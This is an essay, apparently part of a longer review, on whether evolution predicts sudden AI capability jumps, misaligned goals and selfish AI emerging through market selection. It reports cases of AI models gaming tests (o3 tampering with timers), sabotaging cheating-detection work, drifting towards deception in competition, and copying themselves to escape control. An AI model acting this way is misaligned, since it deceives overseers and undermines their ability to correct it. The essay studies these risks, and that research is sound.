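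Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the best-known version of the argument from human evolution in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that some team will build an AI that works well far beyond the situations it was trained on. The AI might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats, much as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn" because he expects the AI's alignment (how far it pursues what its developers intended) to fail at the same time.

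As evidence for the jump, Soares points out that humans broke the trend among animals on many measures. With machines, for example, people fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far heavier loads. He doesn't assume that the AI would improve itself by rewriting its own program, since people far surpass other animals without being able to rewrite their brains.

However, these records mostly show what accumulated knowledge can do, since people set them long after human brains had stopped growing. The records support a sharp left turn only if an AI could build up such knowledge quickly or needed less of it.

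### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) accepts that humans made a sudden jump but argues that its cause is absent from AI development. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Their genes carry information to the next generation but change very slowly.

Pope estimates how much faster learning is than evolution by supposing that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes only one. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Human progress could therefore have accelerated suddenly even if individual brains improved smoothly.

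Evolution worked like a developer who trains a huge number of small models, deletes them all, and then slightly adjusts the design. AI developers instead put most of their computation into training one large model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its measured error. What the model learns is saved in those parameters, so Pope concludes that AI has no enormous amount of wasted learning to recover. He also points out that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

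Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs might do much of the research that improves AI, or they might find their own training data, perhaps by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study as it happens.

### Replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Pope has misread evolutionary history. Many animals already passed on information without genes, for example by teaching their young. In some regions of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit thinks these neurons could support imitation. If apes could already pass on what they learned, this ability can't explain why humans suddenly pulled ahead.

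Kulveit suggests that culture may have begun to evolve by itself, as useful ideas spread from brain to brain and changed. He imagines a 128-bit magic spell that greatly helps anyone who repeats it exactly. Apes might have been able to pass the spell on, but none had discovered it. If something like this happened, the jump in human ability came from a sudden discovery, and AI systems might make one too.

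The experiments in Zambia partly fit this story, because chimpanzees learned a trick from a trained companion after none had discovered it alone. But monkeys rarely imitate new actions, even though they have the neurons Kulveit mentions, and other animals pass on far less than people do through speech. Pope's explanation is still plausible, but we don't know enough about the origins of human culture to be sure of it.

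The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects more generally that we would have taken smooth human progress over millions of years as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that did occur must be some evidence for one. Pope replies that culture would have caused a jump in humans whether or not minds in general tend to improve suddenly, so the human jump is no evidence of such a tendency.

How much evidence the human jump provides depends on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that he is right, in which case the jump was bound to happen whether or not minds tend to improve suddenly. If he is wrong, suppose the jump was certain if minds tend to improve suddenly and had a 10% chance if they don't. The jump then had a 100% chance if minds have this tendency and an 82% chance if they don't, so it favours the tendency by only about 1.2 to 1. If Pope's explanation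 has only a 50% chance of being right, the ratio rises to about 1.8 to 1. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump counts as evidence, but it is weak evidence for anyone who finds Pope's explanation likely.

Mowshowitz also argues that AIs doing AI research would be much like humans teaching other humans, except that there would be many copies working very fast. This is a better objection, because Pope's reasons for expecting a gentler takeoff depend on how much AIs would speed up research. Pope also underestimates how much AI systems forget. Kulveit points out that GPT-4 did not retain new things explained to it in one conversation when the user opened another. Some of this learning survives, because developers can train later models on the output of earlier ones. But an AI that kept everything its copies learned would escape a bottleneck similar to the one Pope describes in animals.

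### Matching evolution to AI

These writers disagree partly because they match the parts of human history to different parts of AI development. The table gives the closest match each writer's argument implies.

| Writer | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | developers' search for better designs, and later the AI's own | an AI's thinking and learning | exact copying of skills between AIs |
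| Christiano | developers' selection of useful systems | no separate match | one of the useful abilities that developers select for |
| Ngo | developers' search, which can overlook simple changes | no separate match | an ability that could appear suddenly after such a change |
| Hanson | no separate match | no separate match | the spread of innovations through the whole economy |
| Soares | training | what a trained AI works out for itself | no separate match |
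| Pope | the search for better network designs and training settings | training by gradient descent | keeping what training has learned, which developers already do |
| Mowshowitz | training | what a trained AI works out for itself | AIs that do AI research and create training data |
| Kulveit | training | learning by a process that training has produced | unknown, but perhaps a new kind of search carried out by many AIs |

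The table shows why Soares and Pope reach such different conclusions. Soares compares evolution to training a single model, so he expects the trained model to improve much faster than training could improve it. Pope compares evolution to the slow search for better designs, and an animal's lifetime to training a model, so he thinks developers already use the faster process.

Pope's comparison better fits how developers train models, because gradient descent directly changes what a network has learned, as experience changes a brain. Soares's comparison would fit better if AIs did most of their learning after training, with little human control. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* likewise attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AIs will act and how closely people will supervise them.

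### Progress up to late 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by about 15 points a year.

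Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% at release, 30% in July and 63% in September. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to nearly 98% in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected the set of problems between those dates.

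Steady improvement in ability can produce such jumps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 8% of these tasks. At 99% it completes 61%, and at 99.9% it completes 95%. An index that combines many tests hides most of these jumps, so its smoothness is partly a result of how Epoch AI calculates it.

The software around a model can also make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day the same model scored 99.9% when the foundation used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. This is a small example of a gain that came from better use of information without a better "brain".

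So far, the index supports Christiano's expectation that AI becomes more useful fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky did better on one forecast. Around the time of their 2021 exchange, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Two AI systems did so in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favouring it by about 2 to 1.

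Thorstad's shrinking returns also fit the index in one respect. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, while the index rose by a roughly constant number of points. But the size of a point on the index is arbitrary, and other measures show faster growth. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. In May METR put one model's result at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its tests can't show whether progress beyond that point is smooth.

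None of these results tests the sharp left turn. Soares expects AIs to seem easy to control until shortly before the jump, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably still doubt him when it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AIs passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't say which levels. This makes his prediction very hard to test, even if it is true. Christiano's prediction about economic growth is also untested. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, as Yudkowsky expected it to until shortly before a sudden takeoff.

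Evidence about AIs that do AI research may come sooner. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the estimates. Pope expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AIs contribute more than people do. The Epoch index shows no such speedup yet. It grew by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the rate since 2024.

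## Does evolution show that AI will not want what it was trained for?

As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, people will check less of it themselves, so the systems' goals will matter more. People often cite evolution as a reason to think that these won't be the goals developers trained the systems to have. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but hardly anyone's goal is to pass on genes.

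The argument runs as follows:

1. Selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes.
2. Our ancestors came to want things that usually went along with spreading genes, such as sex and sweet food.
3. Technology then separated the two. People can have sex without having children, and taste sweetness without taking in any energy.
4. Training also rewards behaviour without choosing the desires behind it. An AI may therefore come to want something that merely went along with reward, and go on pursuing it when the two come apart.

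### From analogy to forecast

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by some internal standard. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though its designer was. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that reduce a network's error. If the resulting network also searches for plans, there are two optimisers, and their standards may differ. Inner misalignment is when a trained system pursues a goal different from the one its training rewarded.

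Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship between the two standards like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects the parameters whose behaviour scores best on average by the training standard, while the network selects its behaviour by its own standard. Because training scores only the behaviour, it can't distinguish between two inner goals that lead the network to do the same things.

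Suppose developers reward an AI for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An AI whose goal is to reach doors will earn the same reward as one whose goal is to reach red things. But in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first will go to the door and the second to the chair.

Training might even favour the wrong goal because pursuing it takes less thinking. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain doesn't need to work this out. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA from experience, so they would have had to be born knowing about it to have the goal of spreading their genes.

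Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Later writers relied on it more heavily. In 2022 Yudkowsky added that farming did not stop people from reproducing and that contraception arrived in a late burst of technology, so an AI's goals might also seem fine until late in its development. Soares included a similar point in his account of the "sharp left turn."

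Yudkowsky and Soares then gave the analogy a central place in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chapter 4, on AI's desires, is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its examples include our taste for ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from how selection worked on our ancestors. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs that didn't care about people and used the world's resources for their own ends would tend to kill us as a side effect.

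People have used the analogy between evolution and AI training in two ways. Some use it to prove that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, which a single case is enough to show. Others use it to estimate how likely such a divergence is in AI, or how large it will be, but one case is weak evidence for that. If someone begins by thinking that every probability of divergence from 0 to 100% is equally likely, one observed divergence raises their average estimate only from 50% to 67%. Even that increase assumes evolution and AI training are alike in the ways that matter. The usual examples are also chosen because they are striking. Desires that still serve their original function, such as thirst, which leads people to drink when they need water, get less attention.

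### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, thinks the argument misdescribes natural selection. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a goal of selection.

Sotala imagines breeding moths for pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "pale" gene variant, 48 carry one pale and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. He lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, each original pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5. The pale variant is fitter, but he was breeding the moths for pale wings, and it would be strange to say he was breeding them for fitness. Sotala thinks nature works the same way, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories made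 dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again.

On this view, we should ask whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. Many people want children for their own sake and take great care of them. People also limited the size of their families through infanticide long before modern contraception. Farmers, for whom children are an asset, have larger families than foragers, for whom they are a burden. Sotala suggests that an AI trained for one constant purpose might keep to it better than people keep to their mixture of competing desires.

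His moths are a poor model of nature in one respect, because a breeder chooses pale wings first and the pale moths' fitness follows from that choice. Nobody chose a colour for the wild moths. Dark wings spread because they helped moths survive and reproduce, and became rarer when they stopped helping. Reproduction explains both changes, so it is reasonable to treat it as what selection favoured.

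His claim that our desires have stayed much the same is more convincing, but old desires can lead to very new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about their families, yet for most of history nobody knew how to eradicate a disease. Vaccines made this possible, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. An AI could likewise keep the same desires and act quite differently once it had more options.

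In a discussion with a critic, Sotala accepted that a goal can have very different results in new circumstances. He rejected only the stronger claim that human history shows an AI will, by default, depart catastrophically far from its training. His objection therefore weakens the evolutionary argument that such a departure is likely, but not the argument that it is possible.

### Humans as an evolutionary success

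Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans have succeeded at what evolution selects for, which he takes to be the number of gene copies. He scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. There are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and died out.

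The missing ruins are weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, no other species became intelligent enough to fail in this way. The population figures are better evidence, but the argument from them depends on how we count. Critics of the essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total.

Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but reduces everyone's offspring by 20% once the whole population has it. The gene will still spread until everyone carries it, and each individual will then leave 16% fewer offspring than before. Forest trees that compete for light are in a similar position.

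Most people do far less to spread their genes than they could. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm to new parents after he had fathered at least 550 children. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, sperm banks would have far more volunteers than they could accept. Even parental love now does less for fitness than it once did. As *The Standard Analogy* points out, industrial societies give people more ways to make their loved ones better off. Paying for a daughter's education may improve her life without giving her parents any more grandchildren.

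Most people don't want to maximise their genes' share of the next generation, so evolution still shows that an AI could end up not wanting what it was trained for. But what people do want has so far been compatible with an enormous number of gene copies. Cannell is right that a mismatch in goals needn't lead to a disastrous result, which is a problem for anyone using evolution to estimate the danger.

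His comparison is less reassuring if one AI gains far more power than everyone else. How well humanity spreads its genes depends on billions of people with different desires, and people with large families offset the childless. In a later discussion, Cannell compared a single dominant AI to a medieval person who took over the world by magic. He gave only a 50 to 90% chance that the resulting world would still be reasonably good by the standard of genetic fitness. Humanity's genetic success may not last either, since the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two.

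### Breeding animals and training machines

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training, and he thinks animal breeding is a closer one. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects that people would probably have both traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond current human levels. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that a breeder can choose the animals' surroundings, much as developers choose the text that a language model learns from.

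Breeding for friendliness has worked in foxes. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia in which only the tamest foxes could breed. Within about six generations, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. Some foxes also had floppy ears or curly tails, which nobody had selected for, although researchers dispute how much the breeding contributed to these changes.

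The main worry about Christiano's comparison is unintended results. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving his own view, replied with the example of tigers, whose orange fur is conspicuous to us but not to the deer they hunt, which have trouble telling orange from green. Selection shaped the parts of the tiger's appearance that deer could see and left the rest free to vary. Developers might likewise produce an AI that behaves well wherever their tests can detect a difference and strangely elsewhere. Even dog breeders, who started with a familiar animal and knew what they wanted, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

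Developers have far more control than breeders. They can show a network billions of examples of the output they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules that fit their training data, so the goal a network ends up with isn't a random pick from all the goals that would earn the same reward. But the simplest rule isn't always the intended one. In the maze, "go to the red thing" may be simpler than "go to the door".

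The philosopher William MacAskill also argued, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that developers can watch an AI in many situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, and can partly inspect how it works. He added that they can train it not to seek power, whereas evolution often favoured animals that sought it.

One defender of the book replied that its argument doesn't rest on evolution alone. The book also claims that some problems will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time about its own goals or has built other AIs. Tests might not reveal these problems. It is similarly hard to find out how someone would behave as emperor of the world, because if we pretended to put them in charge, they probably wouldn't believe us.

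Christiano expects developers to keep training AIs as they gradually become more capable, so the AIs' goals need not survive one enormous change in circumstances. That is a good answer if takeoff is gradual but a much worse one if it is sudden. Although he prefers to compare training to breeding, he still thinks powerful AIs have a good chance of taking control from humanity, and that training an AI to maximise reward doesn't generally produce one that wants reward. He accepts that inner misalignment is possible but objects to using natural selection to judge how hard it is to avoid.

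### What could count against the argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accept that evolution and gradient descent both repeatedly make adjustments according to a measure of success. They think the similarity more or less ends there, because evolution changes genes while gradient descent changes the network itself. The human genome has about three billion letters, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, or more than 30,000 for every letter. Genes can't specify each connection, so Barnett and colleagues, like Pope, compare gradient descent to human learning instead. Children who grow up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

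This disanalogy is real, and Hubinger and colleagues had already noted it. But finer control doesn't solve the problem with the red doors. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter in the maze-running network and still lack any signal that distinguishes redness from doors as the goal. The lending example isn't entirely reassuring either, because many medieval merchants who learned that charging interest was a sin hid the interest in the exchange rates on bills payable abroad.

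Barnett and colleagues also argue that no evidence could refute the book's theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt a coworker who brings in homemade cookies in the same way. She might be generous or trying to poison people, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without some reason to suspect her.

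Comparing AI to a colleague is misleading, because we already know a great deal about people and very few of them are poisoners. We have no comparable record for AIs much more capable than we are. Still, if good behaviour from today's AIs is almost worthless as evidence, the theory's defenders should say what evidence would count.

The book's online material lists six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence that AIs have "alien" drives. They include cheating at programming, flattering users and, in the case of xAI's Grok, praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", and it is unsurprising that systems that learned from human writing behave this way. But the argument from evolution requires only that an AI has a goal its developers didn't intend, and that goal can be a human vice.

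Researchers could test the general claim by training many models in settings where the intended goal and a substitute earn the same reward, then separating the two to see which one the models follow. If they nearly always followed the intended goal, evolution would have been a misleading guide. The claim that an AI will turn on people once it can defeat them is much harder to test in advance. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore strongest against the book's confident forecast and weak against the proof of possibility.

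### Evidence from trained models

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a simple version of this test. They trained an AI on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ran past it to the end. It had played well in training without learning to pursue the coin. This is direct evidence that gradient descent can have this result, so the claim no longer depends on evolution.

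More capable models also do things their developers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR reported that several leading models had cheated on its programming and research tasks. For example, when OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer instead. It cheated in about 30% of attempts on one set of tasks but in less than 1% on another, larger set. METR thought this was partly because models could see how the first set was scored. METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, and o3 answered no each time.

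Language models, unlike early humans, can understand what their makers want. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early from human writing, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. It also warns that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. METR's result is consistent with that warning, at least for some tasks.

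However, o3's cheating is not a close parallel to contraception. If its training gave high marks to programs that passed tests by trickery, the fault would lie in the reward. o3 would be doing what it was rewarded for, like a man who tried to have as many descendants as possible. METR could see what o3 did but not why, so the cheating doesn't show whether o3 wanted a high score or had just learned a habit.

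An experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is closer to the evolutionary case. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks it carried out by itself.

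In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much and earned the same kind of reward, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. What the model learned therefore depended on more than what the training rewarded, which is also the central lesson of the evolutionary analogy. The remedy also supports Christiano, because developers can tell a model what a reward means, which a breeder can't do with a fox.

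These findings are better evidence about AI than contraception is. They can replace the analogy as proof that an AI may not want what it was trained for, but only partly as an estimate of how likely that is. Anthropic's researchers set out to make cheating easy to learn, so their 12% is not a rate for ordinary training. METR's two rates for o3 differ about fortyfold, which suggests that even a single model has no fixed tendency to cheat that could be used to predict its behavior in a new situation. Both teams studied models that people could still monitor and retrain, so neither could observe what an AI would do if no one could correct it.

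## Will competition among AI systems work like natural selection?

The comparison between training and evolution concerns how developers search for a single AI, but in a separate argument, AI systems are the organisms. Companies release many systems, customers keep some and drop others, and developers build new systems from the ones that did well. If this amounts to natural selection, AI systems could acquire traits that no developer wanted, because systems with those traits spread. This could happen even if developers could give an AI exactly the goals they chose, because the developers who chose the least careful goals might outcompete the others.

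### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, heredity and differential reproduction, none of which requires genes or even life. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three.

| Condition | How AI systems can meet it | How they differ from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | companies train different models, and customers fine-tune them (train them further for their own purposes) | new variants come mostly from deliberate changes, since computers copy almost perfectly |
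| Heredity | developers reuse a model's parameters, training data and outputs in its successors | a model can take features from many "parents", including a rival company's models |
| Differential reproduction | popular models run on more computers and attract imitators, while developers retire unpopular ones | people decide which models to copy |

Hendrycks points out that heredity requires only that successors resemble their predecessors. He relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

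Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is any change in the trait between parents and offspring. It is often small in animals but can be very large in AI, because developers can redesign a model between versions.

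*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that natural selection doesn't require reproduction. If so, a population of AI systems could evolve just because some kinds last longer than others.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps something spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males care for every cub would soon lose out to genes that made them kill rivals' cubs.

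Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between armed forces, to shape AI much as natural selection shapes living things. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Companies that check every decision their AIs make will also be slower than those that let their AIs act alone. Hendrycks therefore expects the most widespread systems to be good at seeming useful, hard to switch off and inclined to gain influence. He thinks they could evolve very fast, because an AI generation might last minutes.

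The lawbreaking example depends on how often cheats get caught and what happens to them. Customers might also pay more for an honest AI, since one that deceives regulators for its owner might deceive its owner too. Leading models still take months to develop, so small advantages have had few generations in which to build up.

### When people do the choosing

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions. They argue that this doesn't make selfishness likely, because dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, their puppies resemble them, and some leave far more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders don't let dogs that bite people reproduce.

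Boudry and Friederich think selection tends to produce selfishness when individuals reproduce without supervision and compete to survive. When people control reproduction, the result depends on what those people want. Breeders have bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could do the same with AI, so a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. They think Hendrycks establishes natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 reproduced more than its rivals.

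Christiano compared the training of a single AI to animal breeding, and Boudry and Friederich extend the comparison to the whole market. They also argue that AI developers borrow so freely from one another that lines of descent become tangled, which weakens natural selection. That point is less convincing, because bacteria also swap genes across lineages, and this has helped antibiotic resistance spread.

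They also argue that fierce competition need not make products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators investigate crashes. On military competition, *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version for general readers, argues that no government wants weapons that turn on their makers.

Aviation is a favourable example because crashes are obvious and kill the airline's own customers. Leaded petrol is less favourable. Drivers bought it for decades because it made engines run better, while everyone near a road breathed the lead, and it took regulation to end its use. AI could resemble either case. Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They don't think either problem would favour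 selfishness in particular.

An intelligent AI might work out what people were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. But selection can produce deception without a prior motive. In China, a weed called barnyard grass came to look like rice because farmers kept pulling up the seedlings they could recognise. The grass had no intentions, and the farmers didn't want this result. However, unlike AI developers, who still largely control the copying of their models, the farmers never controlled how the grass reproduced.

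### Choosing between two versions

Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other hard to remove. To see who does the selecting in such a case, suppose a company sells two versions of a customer-service AI, each used by 1,000 firms and equally good at the job. Version A stops as soon as anyone tells it to, while Version B takes weeks to remove because it is tied into the firm's billing and stock records.

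Each year, 30% of the firms using A drop it, but only 10% of those using B do, because B is harder to remove. After one year, 700 firms still use A and 900 still use B. If new customers choose between the versions in the same proportions as the remaining firms, B has 56% of the market after one year and 78% after five. People made every decision, but nobody wanted an AI that was hard to switch off. Darwin called this kind of selection "unconscious", because the people doing it don't intend the result.

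Now suppose the developer notices and updates some of the remaining copies of B each year so that they stop as easily as A. If it updates one in nine, 100 of the 900 become A in the first year, leaving 800 of each, so B stays at half the market. If it updates more than two in nine every year, B eventually disappears. In the Price equation, the customers' decisions are the first term and the developer's updates are the second, and the stronger of the two determines which version gains market share.

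The developer can do this because it can easily test whether an AI switches off. Honesty is harder to test. Suppose one AI resolves 70% of complaints but reports 85%, while another resolves 75% and reports 75%. A customer who sees only the reports will choose the worse and less honest one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this by adding an AI's gains from real ability to its gains from deceiving its evaluators. If the two vary independently, evolution increases both. Measures that don't rely on human judgement would remove the advantage of fooling people, though AIs could still exploit flaws in the measures.

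Safety tests can create a similar problem. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that when developers use these tests to choose which models to build on, models that only appear aligned can spread along with models that really are aligned.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports experiments in which six language-model agents competed in 50 scenarios, some involving bidding for work, and revised their strategies as they went. Without guidance towards honesty, the agents drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. Deceptive strategies also carried over better from one task to another. One agent began winning bids after it learned to deceive, although its abilities hadn't changed. This is evidence that competition can reward deception, but the agents were changing their own behaviour, which is closer to learning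 than to one kind of AI replacing another.

### Could AI evolve without us?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the journal PNAS. Their paper, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems spread in open environments and people lose control. Ecosystems of this kind have reliably produced cheats and parasites in experiments with simple self-copying programs.

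Müller and his co-authors are less confident than Boudry that breeders will stay in charge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their view that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways of escaping it, as pesticides select for resistant insects. They also see an important difference between AI and farm animals, which thousands of years of breeding made easier to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive them.

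They conclude that control over AI reproduction must be complete. The customer-service example suggests that this isn't always necessary, since the developer could eliminate B by updating only some copies each year. But if a few copies of B could block updates, those copies would survive, and updating the rest would help them take over. Control can be imperfect as long as the trait it targets doesn't also help an AI avoid control.

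Boudry replied that they had exaggerated how close this danger is. His Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), argues that the danger depends entirely on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even careful breeders can test only how an AI behaves, so they may miss rare disasters. For example, if a failure happens once in a million uses, 10,000 independent tests have a 99% chance of missing it. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers.

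Those experiments show that some AI systems can copy themselves, which is a real step towards an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve. To evolve in the wild, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and keep finding computers to run on. The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. This principle is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the danger is close. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable tests of when an AI system, including the software around the model, has become able to evolve.

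### Humans and AI as one organism

Natural selection might instead act on humans and AI as a single unit. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that the two could come to depend on each other closely enough for this to happen. Something similar happened with mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and cells now pass them on when they divide.

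People and AI are still far from evolving as a unit. Unlike a cell, which can't replace its mitochondria with another kind, a person can switch AI assistants in an afternoon, and children don't inherit their parents' assistants. Pairs of people and AIs vary, but they don't reproduce as pairs. The Conversation's *The evolution of AI* similarly concludes that current trends are not yet evidence of a major evolutionary transition. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that even a human–AI combination that evolved as a unit might not think as one.

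### Would this selection raise intelligence?

Selection favours whatever spreads best, so competition would raise intelligence only while more intelligent systems spread better. At present they often do, because customers pay for ability and developers try to increase it. But intelligence also costs money to run. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) sets up two markets in which language models answer arithmetic problems. One rewards accuracy, and the other rewards using few tokens, which makes answers cheaper. Where a small model already does a job well enough, a market like the second could favour it over a more intelligent one, much as natural selection shrinks a brain when its benefits don't justify the energy it uses.

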